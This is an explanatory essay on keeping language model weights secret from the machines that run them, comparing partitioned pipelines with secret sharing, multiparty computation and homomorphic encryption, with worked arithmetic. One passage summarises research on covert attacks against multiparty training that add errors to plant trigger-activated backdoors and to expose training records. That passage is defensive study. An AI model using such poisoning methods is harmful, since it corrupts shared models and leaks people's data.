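# Keeping model weights secret from the machines that run them: cryptography compared with partition

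## Who could copy a model, and what would it mean to stop them?

A neural network has an architecture, which is the plan of its calculations, and weights, which are the numbers set by training. Companies that sell access to language models guard the weights because they are most of what the company's spending on training produced. Anyone with the architecture and a full set of weights can run the model, alter it or resell it without repeating the training.

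Weights are hard to keep secret when someone else owns the machine that computes with them. Researchers have proposed two broad remedies. Cryptographic methods let a machine compute on weights that it cannot read. Structural methods divide the network so that no single machine holds all of it, and some designs also keep changing the pieces so that parts collected at different times do not fit together. Both aim to prevent model extraction, in which someone entitled only to help run a model or to query it obtains a working copy.

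### What there is to copy

Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta, has 16 layers and about a billion weights. It is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of 2,048 numbers, a length called the model's width. Each layer then updates these lists by multiplying them by weight matrices, mixing information between tokens in a step called attention, and applying nonlinear functions that contain no weights. The lists that one layer passes to the next are called activations. After the last layer, a final matrix converts them into a probability for each possible next token.

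A layer needs nothing from the rest of the network except the activations that arrive from the layer before, so the stack comes apart easily. Put layers 1 to 4 on one machine, 5 to 8 on another, and so on. The result is four pipeline stages, each a block of consecutive layers that one participant holds. If X₀ is the input and θᵢ stands for the weights of stage i, the whole model is

Xᵢ = fᵢ(Xᵢ₋₁; θᵢ), for i = 1, 2, 3, 4,

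with X₄ as the output. The second participant receives X₁, computes X₂ and sends it on. For a text of 1,024 tokens, X₁ is a table of about 2.1 million numbers. This participant never needs θ₁, θ₃ or θ₄, but in an ordinary pipeline it can read θ₂ in full.

A thief does not need a model's original weights, because different weights can give the same answers. For example, multiplying the last matrix of stage 1 by an invertible matrix and the first matrix of stage 2 by its inverse makes those weights look entirely different without changing the model's answers. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2025) uses this property as a defence. Its models, called UPMs, regularly change the stages with such matrices, so that stages copied at different times do not fit together. Exact recovery of the weights is therefore a poor definition of theft. *Towards Provable (In)Secure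 Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) treats protection against exact recovery as too weak a goal for practice, since an attacker can profit from a released model without restoring the original weights.

### Routes to a copy

A host, meaning a party whose machine runs all or most of the model for the owner, can read the weights out of memory. Without protection, this takes about as much effort as copying a large file.

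A participant who holds one stage must get the others to copy the whole model. In the four-stage example, they could copy their stage, leave and rejoin under a new name. If they were given a different stage each time, they would have the complete model after four stays. Long and colleagues call this a piecewise Sybil attack, after the general term for one attacker who poses as many users.

The remaining route requires no access to any machine that runs the model. A customer can query the model and train a second one to imitate its answers. Encryption and partition mostly don't prevent this, because a useful model has to answer someone. The threat model in *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) assigns extraction attacks to a mechanism separate from the encryption. The comparison between cryptography and partition is therefore mainly about reading and collecting,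 though learning from answers limits what either can achieve.

### Whose machines, and whose model

*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several ways of deploying a language model by which party controls each layer of the service. Three settings matter for weight secrecy.

In the most familiar setting, the owner runs the model on its own server, and clients send prompts and receive text without the weights leaving that server. *SpliTEE* (2026) lists keeping the weights secret from the user among its goals and calls this "readily achieved" by remote hosting. Protecting the client's privacy is harder, since the provider would normally see every prompt. In *ENSI* (2025), the client encrypts its input, the server computes on the encrypted data with its own weights, and the client decrypts the result. Talaria, the system in *Your Inference Request Will Become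 a Black Box* (2026), runs operations that use weights on the provider's hardware and the rest in a protected virtual machine, where the client may watch the pattern of computation but does not see the parameters.

An owner may instead want to use an untrusted host to save money. The design in *SLIP* (2024) gives most of the computation to a cheap, low-security machine and the rest to an expensive, secure one. Another reason is that customers such as banks, hospitals and governments often have a model run in an environment that they control or audit, as Zhou and colleagues note. Ideally, the host could run the program without being able to understand it, which cryptographers call obfuscation. *SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) explains why nobody uses obfuscation for neural networks. It cites an estimate that obfuscating a simple AND function on 32 bits takes 23.5 minutes and produces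 an 11.6-gigabyte program that needs 77 seconds per evaluation.

In the third setting, the model has no single owner, and many strangers pool their computers to train and then serve it. *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence* (Long, 2024), an essay for the research lab Pluralis, notes that Meta trained its Llama 3 model of about 400 billion weights on 16,000 high-end graphics processors, far more than volunteers are likely to donate. Contributors would want payment, and that money would have to come from selling access to the model. If any contributor can copy the model, there is little left to sell. Existing networks do not address this problem. Petals, for example, splits a model among volunteers and has reached 6 tokens a second on a model of 70 billion weights, but according to the essay it has no mechanism to prevent extraction of the weights.

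The absence of an owner changes the problem more than the number of machines does. An owner who uses an untrusted host already has the weights and can choose which part to release, or encrypt them first. When strangers train a model together, no trusted party has a master copy, and the participants must keep the weights secret from one another while jointly producing them. Pluralis is conducting open training runs with multiple participants, so this setting exists in practice, but that alone is not evidence that the models in those runs resist copying.

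### What an attacker may do

Cryptographers classify attackers before claiming security against them. *Secure Multiparty Computation for Privacy-Preserving Data Mining* (Lindell and Pinkas, 2009) defines a semi-honest adversary as one that follows the protocol exactly but tries to learn from everything it sees, and a malicious adversary as one that may depart from the protocol in any way. Lindell and Pinkas call the semi-honest model rather weak, though realistic for some settings.

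A semi-honest adversary, which follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the data it handles, is often able to copy weights. For example, a pipeline participant can perform every calculation correctly and also save its stage of the model to disk. A malicious participant might also depart from the protocol, for instance by sending activations designed to make the replies more informative. Most published work on running transformers under encryption does not cover such behaviour. Of the 62 systems examined in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026), 55 assume a semi-honest adversary, 4 assume a malicious one, and 3 were unclear.

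Attackers can also form a coalition, which may be a group of participants who pool what they have seen or one attacker using several identities. The standard definitions treat both cases as a single adversary who controls some subset of the parties. Many guarantees hold only below a stated number of corrupted parties, so a rule that tolerates ten dishonest accounts offers little protection if an attacker can easily open an eleventh. Long and colleagues require each participant to prove possession of at least one machine that can run a stage. They assume that any attacker controls only a small fraction of the machines and that most participants are honest.

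An attacker can collect more of a model over time than a count of dishonest parties suggests. In what Lindell and Pinkas call the static model, the same parties are corrupt from beginning to end. In the proactive model, an attacker controls a party for a certain period, after which the party may become honest again. A participant who leaves and rejoins to see a different part of the weights resembles the proactive case. This attacker may hold only one position at a time but keeps the copies from all the earlier ones. A design can therefore be safe against every coalition of a given size on any one day and still leak the model over a year.

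### Hidden from whom?

The phrase "private inference" can be misunderstood because inference (running a trained model) involves two secrets that may belong to different people. The user wants to hide the input, and the model's owner wants to hide the weights. Zhou and colleagues point out that research on cryptographic inference assumes the provider may try to learn the user's input, whereas research on model stealing treats the provider as the victim.

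Das and colleagues found that 49 of their 62 systems protect both the input and the model, but they define model privacy as hiding the server's weights from the client. This is the protection an owner needs when they run the server themselves, as in *ENSI*. It does not help an owner who distrusts the server, because the server in such a system can read the weights.

A protocol can also protect the weights without protecting the user's input. The protocol of Jain and colleagues gives the input in plain form to both the owner's trusted machine and the untrusted host, and hides only the part of the weights that the owner has kept back. A user with a confidential medical question would gain no privacy from it. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting it, can protect either queries or weights, and *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data*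 distinguishes the two cases. The server may hold readable weights only if the model's owner agrees to share them with it.

### Proof and price

A claim that nobody can copy a model may be based on a proof about everything an attacker could learn, or on an estimate of the resources that known attacks require.

Lindell and Pinkas explain provable security by comparing a real protocol with an imaginary arrangement in which an incorruptible outsider collects everyone's secret inputs, performs the calculation and gives each party only its result. The real protocol is secure if no attacker can do more harm in it than in the imaginary arrangement. For a semi-honest attacker, the proof consists of constructing a simulator, an efficient program that receives only what the attacker is allowed to know and uses it to produce a fake record of the protocol's messages. If no efficient test can distinguish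 the fake record from a real one, the attacker learns nothing new from the real messages, because the attacker could have generated their equivalent alone. In the version that Jain and colleagues use for an untrusted host, the simulator receives the model's input, its output and the host's own part of the weights.

Some of these proofs hold against attackers with unlimited computing power, provided that the channels between honest parties are private. Secret sharing can give this security by splitting a number into random-looking shares, so that too few of them reveal nothing about it. Other proofs assume that a mathematical problem, such as factoring large integers, is hard. Mathematicians widely believe these assumptions but have not proved them.

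Even a protocol with a perfect security proof can't hide what the output itself reveals. In the model y = wx, which has a single weight w, a protocol may hide w throughout the calculation, but an attacker who submits x = 1 gets w as the output. Large models are harder to copy this way, but the same principle applies. Jain and colleagues include it in their definition by calling a division of the weights safe if the host's part helps an attacker no more than ordinary queries to the complete model would.

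The other kind of guarantee concerns price. Long and colleagues express it as an excludability ratio:

E = C(M′) / C(M)

M is the protected model, and C(M) is the compute needed to train it from scratch. M′ is a model of equivalent performance that an attacker obtains, and C(M′) is the compute needed to obtain it, including any compute spent on participating. "Equivalent" means within a chosen tolerance on a chosen measure. The ratio C(M′)/C(M) is 1 for anyone who trains the model again from scratch. It is close to 0 for an attacker who collects every stage of an unprotected pipeline, because participating takes very little compute compared with the whole training run.

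Long and colleagues measured an intermediate value of E on Llama 3.2 1B. They assumed that an attacker had collected every layer, but in mutually incompatible versions, so they stitched the layers together and trained the resulting model until it worked again. They judged the model by its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Reaching a perplexity of 20 took about 60% of the compute needed to get there by training from scratch, so E was about 0.6.

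The right ratio of extraction cost to training cost is debatable. In his 2024 essay, Long argued that extraction should cost more than training, which means a ratio above 1. The later paper accepts a lower ratio, reasoning that even one above 0.1 very likely puts a large model out of reach of individual attackers and coalitions. Whether it does depends on the attacker: if a training run costs $200 million, extraction at a ratio of 0.1 would cost $20 million, which would stop a hobbyist but perhaps not a rival company.

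A more serious weakness is that the definition assumes the attack in question is the best one possible, which no experiment can establish. An experiment measures only the resources needed for attacks that someone has tried, and a better attack can only lower that figure. For example, TaylorMLP, a scheme for releasing a model in altered form, was presented with informal arguments that users could not recover the original weights, but Yang and colleagues later recovered them.

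Lindell and Pinkas, writing about personal data, argue that a protocol needs a proof of security because a breach cannot be undone. They reject deploying a plausible protocol and replacing it once it fails. If efficient protocols cannot meet a strict definition of security, they recommend relaxing the definition and keeping the proof. The same argument applies to model weights, since nobody can recall a copy once it is out. Long and colleagues reject cryptographic protection for their network because they consider its computation and communication prohibitive at the scale of large models.

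## How can several machines compute with weights that none of them can read?

Under secure multi-party computation (MPC), every machine holds a number for every weight and takes part in every layer, but cannot read any of the weights. A participant in an ordinary pipeline, by contrast, can read its own stage of the model.

### Sharing, adding and multiplying

In additive secret sharing, the owner of a model splits each weight into shares, one for each machine. Suppose the model has a single weight, w = 7, and all arithmetic is modulo 100, which means keeping only the last two digits. The owner draws a random number from 0 to 99, say 58, and gives it to machine A. Machine B gets 7 − 58 = −51, which is 49 modulo 100. The two shares add up to 107, which is 7 modulo 100. Machine A would have been just as likely to receive 58 if the weight had been 3 or 90, so its operator can learn nothing about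 w from that share, however much computing power the operator has. The same is true of machine B's share.

A customer with the input x = 12 can share it in the same way, as 31 and 81. To add w and x, each machine adds its own two shares. A gets 89 and B gets 130, which is 30 modulo 100, and these are shares of 19. The machines don't need to communicate to do this. They can also multiply a shared number by a public one. For example, tripling both shares triples the secret.

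Multiplying two secrets is harder. The product (58 + 49) × (31 + 81) contains the terms 58 × 81 and 49 × 31, each of which mixes a share on A with a share on B, and neither machine may show its shares to the other. The standard solution, which *SecP-Tuning* (2025) sets out for a system that adapts language models under MPC, uses a Beaver triple. This consists of two random numbers a and b and their product c, all of which the machines hold only as shares. Here a = 23, b = 64 and c = 72:

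| Value | Machine A | Machine B | Sum modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | 58 | 49 | 7 |
| x | 31 | 81 | 12 |
| a | 90 | 33 | 23 |
| b | 15 | 49 | 64 |
| c = ab | 40 | 32 | 72 |
| d = w − a | 68 | 16 | 84 |
| e = x − b | 16 | 32 | 48 |
| wx | 52 | 32 | 84 |

The machines subtract their shares to get shares of d and e, then send these to each other, so that both know d = 84 and e = 48. Because w = d + a and x = e + b,

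wx = (d + a)(e + b) = de + db + ea + c.

Every term on the right is now a public number, a shared number, or a public number times a shared one. Each machine can therefore compute its share of the total on its own, and A also adds the public term de. The results are 52 and 32, which add up to 84 = 7 × 12.

Publishing d is safe because a is random and neither machine knows it, so 84 is as likely a result for one weight as for any other. This protection fails if the machines reuse a for another weight, because the difference between the two published numbers would equal the difference between the two weights. A large model therefore needs a great many triples. The triples do not depend on the weights or the input, so they can be prepared in advance. *Sigma* (Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues, 2024) describes two sources for such material, a trusted dealer or a further protocol between the two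 machines.

Weights are mostly fractions, which these systems convert to whole numbers. *Puma* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) works modulo 2⁶⁴ and uses 18 binary digits for the fraction, so a weight of 0.37 becomes 0.37 × 2¹⁸, or about 96,993. Multiplying two such numbers doubles the number of fractional digits, so the machines must cut off the excess. If each machine cuts its own share, the result can be wrong. Dropping the last digit of 7 should leave 0, but dropping it from the shares 58 and 49 leaves 5 and 4, which add up to 9. Some systems still let each machine truncate alone, because this adds almost no work. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that this shortcut does not meet the standard definition of security, and they use a protocol that requires more work instead.

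### From one product to a transformer layer

The same method works for whole matrices. For a weight matrix W and a table of activations X, the dealer supplies shares of random matrices A and B of the same sizes and of their product C. The machines publish D = W − A and E = X − B, and compute shares of

WX = DE + DB + AE + C.

Treating the matrices as units saves much communication. If W is 2,048 by 2,048 and the text has 1,024 tokens, the product involves about 4.3 billion multiplications. With a separate triple for each multiplication, the machines would have to publish 8.6 billion numbers. With a matrix triple, they publish only D and E, about 6.3 million numbers, in a single round (one exchange of messages).

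Much of a transformer layer consists of matrix products. The attention step multiplies the activations by three weight matrices to produce queries, keys and values. It multiplies the queries by the keys to get a table of scores, uses the scores to weight the values, and applies a fourth weight matrix. A feed-forward step then applies two more weight matrices. These products are most of the work in ordinary computing, but Das and colleagues find that the operations between them dominate under MPC. The products still generate traffic that grows with the size of the model, and they take more resources when the weights are secret-shared than when one party knows them.

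Three kinds of nonlinear operation cause most of the expense. Softmax turns a row of attention scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ − m) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ − m),

where m is the largest score in the row. GELU, in the feed-forward step, returns almost 0 for very negative inputs and almost x for large positive ones. Normalisation rescales each token's activations by dividing them by a square root. None of these is a sum or a product, so the machines have to build them out of sums and products.

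Even deciding whether a shared number is below 50 takes several rounds. Neither share, 58 or 49, is enough to determine that the secret is 7, so the machines must convert their shares into shares of each binary digit of the sum. Carrying from one digit to the next requires communication. In *SecP-Tuning*, a comparison takes log₂ ℓ + 1 rounds for ℓ-bit numbers, or 7 rounds for 64 bits. Finding the largest of 1,024 scores takes ten successive levels of comparison, or about 70 rounds.

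For exponentials, *SecP-Tuning* uses the approximation exp(x) ≈ (1 + x/2⁸)^(2⁸), which means squaring a number eight times in succession. For division it repeatedly improves a guess y for 1/x:

yₙ₊₁ = yₙ(2 − x yₙ).

With an initial guess of 0.2 for 1/4, this gives 0.24 and then 0.2496. The default is ten repetitions, each with two successive multiplications, and the initial guess requires another exponential. Altogether, one softmax over 1,024 scores takes more than a hundred rounds, compared with one for a matrix product. The machines can process many rows at the same time, but they can't start a round until they have the results of the previous one.

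Designers can reduce this overhead by changing the model. MPCFormer, an earlier system, replaces GELU and softmax with simpler functions and then retrains the model to recover the lost accuracy. It also simplifies normalisation. When Dong and colleagues simplified normalisation in the same way in an unencrypted language model, its score on a test of grammatical judgement fell from 0.616 to −0.020, where guessing would score 0.

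Puma instead approximates the original functions closely enough to make retraining unnecessary. Its version of GELU returns 0 for inputs below −4, returns the input unchanged above 3, and uses two polynomials in between. The machines compute all the pieces and three secret comparisons, then multiply each piece by a secret 0 or 1, so that no machine finds out which piece applied. The largest error is about 0.014. For softmax, the machines first subtract the maximum, which makes every exponent negative. They set the exponential to 0 for exponents below −14, where the true value is too small for 18 binary digits to represent, and need only five squarings for the rest. They also replace the separate divisions in each row with one reciprocal and multiplications.

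Looking up a token's initial activations by row number would reveal the token. Puma's machines instead compare the secret token number with every entry in the vocabulary, which gives a shared list with a single 1 in it, and multiply this list by the table of initial activations. Across three BERT-type models and three tasks, Puma's scores differed from those of the unprotected models by at most 0.011. Llama-7B, a model with seven billion weights, produced exactly the same tokens as it does without encryption.

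### Where the weights are

How much these methods protect a model's owner depends on who runs the machines and what each receives. The most common arrangement has only a client and a server. Das and colleagues classify 27 of 62 systems as two-party and another 16 as client–server. *An Efficient Private GPT Never Autoregressively Decodes* (2025) presents this arrangement as a way to avoid choosing between the client uploading private data and the owner handing over a private model. The server normally belongs to the model's owner and holds the weights in readable form, so the cryptography hides them only from the client.

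To hide the weights from every machine, the owner has to split them into shares and keep the original elsewhere. *SecP-Tuning* gives each of two servers one share of every weight, and a trusted third party supplies the random numbers. The servers must not collude, because together they could reconstruct the model.

Puma uses three computing machines, which need not include the owner's or the client's. It splits each secret into three shares and gives every machine two of them, which is called replicated secret sharing. For example, the shares of w = 7 could be 58, 20 and 29. The first machine holds 58 and 20, the second 20 and 29, and the third 29 and 58. Each machine lacks one share, so it cannot work out the weight alone, but any two machines can by combining their shares.

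The overlap makes Beaver triples unnecessary. If the shares of x = 12 are 31, 45 and 36, the product wx is the sum of nine smaller products, and for each of these some machine holds both factors. The first machine computes

58 × 31 + 20 × 31 + 58 × 45 = 5,028,

or 28 modulo 100. The other two get 25 and 31 in the same way, and the three results add up to 84. Each machine now has only one share of the product, so it sends a copy to a neighbour to restore the overlap. Before doing so, it adds a random mask to hide the result. The three masks add up to 0 and therefore do not change the product.

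Gupta and colleagues designed Sigma for two machines and a dealer. It uses function secret sharing, in which the dealer splits the functions that the machines will apply, while both machines see the same masked version of each value. Suppose the machines need to compute whether x = 12 is below 50. The dealer has chosen a secret mask of 37, so both machines see 12 + 37 = 49. The dealer could prepare a table with 100 lines, in which line 49 has the right answer for 12, line 50 the right answer for 13, and so on. It would add a secret output mask to every entry, split each entry into two additive shares, and give each machine one table of shares, which alone reveals neither the mask nor the answer. Both machines look up line 49, and their two entries add up to the masked answer.

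For 50-bit numbers, such a table would have about a quadrillion lines. Function secret sharing compresses each machine's table into a short key, from which the machine can compute any line it needs. Sigma builds its comparisons from tables with a 1 on one secret line and 0 everywhere else. The paper's formula gives a key of about 5,800 bits for such a table with 50-bit inputs.

Other functions need more than a comparison, and Gupta and colleagues keep their tables small by using properties of each function. GELU is nearly the same as max(x, 0). The difference is negligible outside the range from −4 to 4 and symmetrical around 0, so a table of 256 entries is enough to correct for it. This reduces GELU to five rounds in the version for graphics processors. For exponentials, two tables of 256 entries each replace one of 65,536.

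The two machines in Sigma belong to the client and the model's provider, so the provider still has the unmasked weights. The client receives them only in masked form. The dealer never handles the weights, but it must be trusted not to give the client the masks, because the client could subtract them and read the model.

*High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that most MPC systems for neural networks support at most four participants. Its protocol handles larger groups with Shamir secret sharing, which hides a number in a polynomial. To share w = 7 so that any two participants can recover it, the owner draws a random slope, say 30, and forms the line f(z) = 7 + 30z. Arithmetic is now modulo 101, because the method needs a prime modulus. Participant 1 gets f(1) = 37, participant 2 gets f(2) = 67, participant 3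 gets f(3) = 97, and so on for each further participant. Any two points determine the line, and therefore the weight f(0) = 7, but a single point is compatible with every possible weight. With a polynomial of degree t, recovering the weight takes t + 1 participants.

Participants can add and multiply such shares locally, but the product of two lines is a parabola, which takes three points to determine. Each further multiplication would raise the degree again until the group was too small to recover the result. The participants therefore add a shared random mask to each product and send the masked shares to one participant, who reconstructs the masked value and shares it out again with the original degree. Everyone then subtracts the mask. The group must have at least 2t + 1 members for this to work, so a majority must be honest.

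Zhang and colleagues reduce the traffic by packing several secrets into one polynomial, but the scheme then withstands fewer colluding participants. With 11 participants and polynomials of degree 5, the number falls from five to three if each polynomial carries three secrets. They assumed semi-honest participants and tested the protocol on image-recognition networks, so its performance on large language models remains an open question.

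A system may use more than one sharing format, since the best format for matrix products is often poor for comparisons. In *SoK*, Zbudila, Suresh and colleagues (2025) survey the formats in use and propose ways to convert between them.

### What the security proof covers

In the multiplication with a Beaver triple, a simulator can fake an attacker's record without knowing the secrets w and x. Machine A holds its own shares 58, 31, 90, 15 and 40, and receives 16 and 32 from B. In a real run, each of these seven numbers is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 99, independently of the others. The simulator can therefore draw seven random numbers from that range, and nobody could distinguish them from a real record.

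If the machines then reveal the product to each other, A also receives B's final share, 32. The simulator cannot draw this number at random, because it and A's own share, 52, must add up to 84. The simulator must therefore be given the output, so that it can subtract 52. Because the simulator is given the output, no such proof covers what the output itself reveals.

A transformer consists of many such steps in sequence. In Puma, every layer starts and ends with shares, so the machines can run any number of layers without exposing what passes between them. Gupta and colleagues prove each building block secure separately, then apply a general theorem about running secure protocols in sequence. Their guarantee holds only against a semi-honest attacker who controls one of the two machines from the start and has limited computing power. The limit on computing power is needed because the short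 keys depend on a pseudorandom generator, which an unlimited attacker could break.

These proofs leave much about the model unprotected. Machines can't multiply shared matrices without knowing their dimensions, or run a protocol for GELU without knowing that the model uses GELU. Das and colleagues note that the architecture, the dimensions and the length of the text usually remain visible. Dong and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues both leave it to other defences to stop attacks that use the model's answers.

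### When a machine cheats

A semi-honest proof no longer applies once a machine departs from the protocol, which it can do by changing a single number. If machine A changes its final share from 52 to 57, the product becomes 89 instead of 84. A has added exactly 5 to the result without knowing w, x or the correct product.

Some researchers have argued that established companies would not take this risk, since a tampered model would perform badly and the culprit would lose its reputation. *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (Jagielski, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) tests that argument for training. In its setting, clients send secret-shared data to several servers, which jointly train a model, and one attacker controls some of the servers. The attacker is allowed only to add errors to the results of multiplications, because nearly all semi-honest protocols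 permit this, and must choose each error without seeing the data or the current weights.

The researchers first worked out how such errors affect individual operations. For example, an error in the last step of a comparison reverses its result, and adding a large constant to the input fixes the result at 0 or 1. They combined these effects into three ways of manipulating the gradient, the correction that each training example makes to the weights. An attacker can shift the gradient by a fixed amount, scale it up, or in some models set nearly all of it to zero.

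They then trained small models (logistic regression and simple neural networks) on standard datasets, including pictures of clothing, hospital records and census data. In one attack, the attacker trained a similar model on its own data, calculated a gradient that would plant a backdoor in it, and added this gradient to the shared training run. The logistic regression models then misclassified at least 99.9% of inputs containing the attacker's trigger. Their accuracy on normal inputs fell by at most 2.3 percentage points, too little to be an obvious sign of tampering. A different method planted backdoors in two-layer neural networks and lowered their accuracy by at most 4 points.

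Other attacks exposed the training data. In one, the attacker scaled an example's gradient towards an arbitrary class, which made the example look mislabelled. Models tend to memorise such examples, so it became easier to tell whether a particular record had been used in training. For logistic regression on the hospital records, the attacker identified 76% of the records that had been used, up from 3% without tampering, while wrongly flagging 0.1% of those that had not. With a scaling factor of 10,000 in the last step of training, the attacker could reconstruct a training picture, with an average error of 1.7% of the pixel range for logistic regression. This attack is easy to notice because it reduces the model to random guessing. The attacker also has to read the trained weights to recover the picture, so the method would not work directly in a network that never reveals them.

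The backdoors need no such access, and secrecy might make them harder to find because nobody could inspect the weights. However, Jagielski and colleagues tested the attacks only on small models, in a simulator that computes on unencrypted numbers rather than in a working MPC system. They expect the results to carry over to larger models. Their attacks target the training data and the model's behaviour rather than copy the weights, but they cite earlier work in which a cheating client used the same kind of error during inference to steal a server's model.

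Protocols secure against malicious parties would stop all of these attacks. They commonly attach an authentication code to every shared value. The parties hold shares of a secret key k that none of them knows, and for each value w they also hold shares of a tag, kw. Working modulo 101 again, let k = 17, with shares 60 and 58. For w = 7, with shares 58 and 50, the tag is 17 × 7 = 119, which reduces to 18, and its shares could be 44 and 75.

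Suppose the machines reveal w to each other, and A dishonestly sends 63 instead of 58. Both now take the value to be 12. To check it, each machine multiplies its share of the key by 12 and subtracts the result from its share of the tag. Each commits to its answer before seeing the other's, so neither can adjust its answer to fit. A should get 31 and B gets 86. These add up to 16 modulo 101. A correct value would have given 0, so B stops the protocol. To pass the check, A would have to alter its answer by exactly its error times the key, 5 × 17. A has only a share of the key, so it would have to guess, with a 1 in 101 chance of success. With the much larger numbers in real systems, the chance is negligible.

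This simple version works only if the modulus is prime. Modulo 100, multiplying an error of 50 by any key gives either 0 or 50, so a cheat could guess the correction half the time.

The parties compute a tag for each value as they go. The tag of a sum is the sum of the tags, and multiplication works as before if the Beaver triples have tags too. If a machine introduces an error, the parties therefore detect it when they check the values they have revealed. They can postpone these checks and combine many into one, as long as they finish before anyone releases the output. When a check fails, the honest parties stop without correcting the result, so an attacker who doesn't mind being noticed can still prevent them from getting an answer.

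Tags roughly double what each machine stores and computes, and they also add work to the preparation phase. Jagielski and colleagues therefore looked for less demanding partial defences. Protecting only the softmax or similar function at the end of the model would block most of the attacks that scale gradients, and in one system this function takes less than 1% of the computing time. Attacks that shift gradients are harder to block because they can target any of many multiplications. One of them altered about 1.5 million, so checking one multiplication in 50,000 at random would almost certainly detect it. But the researchers do not know how to build a protocol that makes such spot checks both efficient and unpredictable, and an attacker might succeed by altering far fewer multiplications.

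Full protection may add less overhead than this suggests, at least for inference. Mosformer, a system by Cheng, Xia and colleagues (2025), combines function secret sharing with security against malicious parties. On BERT and GPT-2, its online phase matches or outperforms those of leading semi-honest systems, but this comparison excludes the preparation phase.

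## From whom does encrypted inference hide the weights?

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a single machine do arithmetic on encrypted numbers that it cannot read. Unlike MPC, it doesn't require a second machine whose operator refuses to collude. Most systems that run language models under FHE use it to protect the customer's prompt. The host keeps the weights in readable form, so they are hidden from the customer but not from the host.

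### Arithmetic on encrypted numbers

Most recent FHE systems for machine learning use a scheme called CKKS, after its inventors Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song. It works on real numbers and gives approximate results. Polyakov (2021), in *Homomorphic Encryption for PALISADE Users*, explains it as arithmetic with a fixed scaling factor. Suppose a customer wants to encrypt 0.37 with a scaling factor of 1,000. They turn it into 370 and add a small random error, say 2, to get 372. Let the secret key be s = 3 and let all arithmetic be modulo 1,000,000. The customer draws a random number a = 412,703 and computes b = 372 − as, which is 762,263. The ciphertext is the pair (a, b). To decrypt it, the customer computes

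b + as = 762,263 + 1,238,109 = 2,000,372,

which is 372 modulo 1,000,000, or roughly 0.37. In the real scheme a, b and s are polynomials with thousands of coefficients. The error, or noise, is essential: without it, anyone could find s by solving ordinary equations.

To add two encrypted numbers, the server adds the pairs. To multiply the encrypted 0.37 by a weight of 2.5 that it can read, it multiplies both a and b by 2,500. The result decrypts to 930,000, at a scale of a million. The server restores the old scale by dividing both numbers and the modulus by 1,000. After rounding, the ciphertext is (758, 658) with a modulus of 1,000, and it decrypts to 658 + 3 × 758 = 2,932, which is 932 modulo 1,000. The result, 0.932, differs slightly from the exact product, 0.925, because the weight multiplied the original error by 2.5 and the rounding added a little more.

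A modulus of 1,000 leaves no room for another multiplication. Real systems start with a much larger modulus and lose part of it, called a level, at each multiplication in a sequence. The number of levels used depends on the longest chain of multiplications, not the total number. For example, Polyakov computes abcd as (ab)(cd), which takes two levels instead of three.

A ciphertext normally holds a list of numbers, each in its own slot. Polyakov puts the number of slots between about 2,000 and 64,000. An addition or multiplication acts on every slot at once, and a rotation shifts all the numbers along by a chosen number of slots. With 32,768 slots, one ciphertext can hold the activations of 16 tokens in Llama 3.2 1B, so 64 ciphertexts can hold those of a 1,024-token text.

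When the levels run out, the server can restore them by bootstrapping. It starts by treating the exhausted pair (758, 658) as a ciphertext with a much larger modulus. The pair now decrypts to 2,932 instead of 932, because decryption no longer reduces the result modulo 1,000. The server doesn't know how many multiples of 1,000 to subtract, so it applies a polynomial that approximates the remainder after division by 1,000. *Low-Latency Bootstrapping for CKKS using Roots of Unity* (2026) describes a procedure in which the server first moves the coefficients of the encrypted polynomial into slots, so that it can reduce them all at the same time, and then moves them back. Bootstrapping is slow and adds some error. *Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026) cites several earlier systems in which it took up most of the running time.

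### One matrix and one curve

Slots make it awkward to multiply a matrix by a vector, because each output mixes numbers from different slots. The usual solution is to cut the matrix into diagonals. Take the activations x = (1, 2, 3) and the weight matrix with rows (2, 1, 3), (4, 1, 2) and (1, 5, 2). The server rotates the encrypted activations and multiplies each version by one diagonal:

| Rotation | Encrypted activations | Diagonal of weights | Product |
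|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 2 | 2, 2, 6 |
| 1 | 2, 3, 1 | 1, 2, 1 | 2, 6, 1 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 4, 5 | 9, 4, 10 |
| Sum | | | 13, 12, 17 |

The sum is the correct product, and the calculation uses only one level. But for a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, this simple method needs 2,047 rotations, each of which takes a lot of computation. It also leaves most slots empty when a model generates text one token at a time. Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026), in *Cachemir*, fill the empty slots with interleaved copies of the activations, so that one multiplication covers several diagonals. Their method still uses only one level, and it needs about a seventh as many rotations as an earlier method that they adapted for comparison.

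Nonlinear functions need a polynomial substitute, since the server can only add, multiply and rotate. Llama models use SiLU, which is x/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Between −2 and 2, the polynomial

p(x) = 0.5x + 0.2446x² − 0.01355x⁴

stays within 0.007 of it. For an encrypted x = 1.5, the server squares the ciphertext to get 2.25, squares that to get 5.0625, multiplies by the coefficients and adds. The result is 1.232, where the true value is 1.226, and the calculation uses three levels. Outside the chosen range the polynomial is useless. At x = 6 it gives −5.76, while SiLU gives 5.99.

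A wider range requires a polynomial of higher degree, which uses more levels. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, give a bound on the degree that grows in proportion to the width of the range. Language models need a wide range because a few of their activations are far larger than the rest, and every slot has to use a polynomial that covers the largest. Fan and colleagues therefore use a version of the model whose weights spread these large values over many coordinates. They set the ranges by running the model on sample texts, but a new prompt may produce values outside them, so they add safety margins and checks.

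### The customer's key

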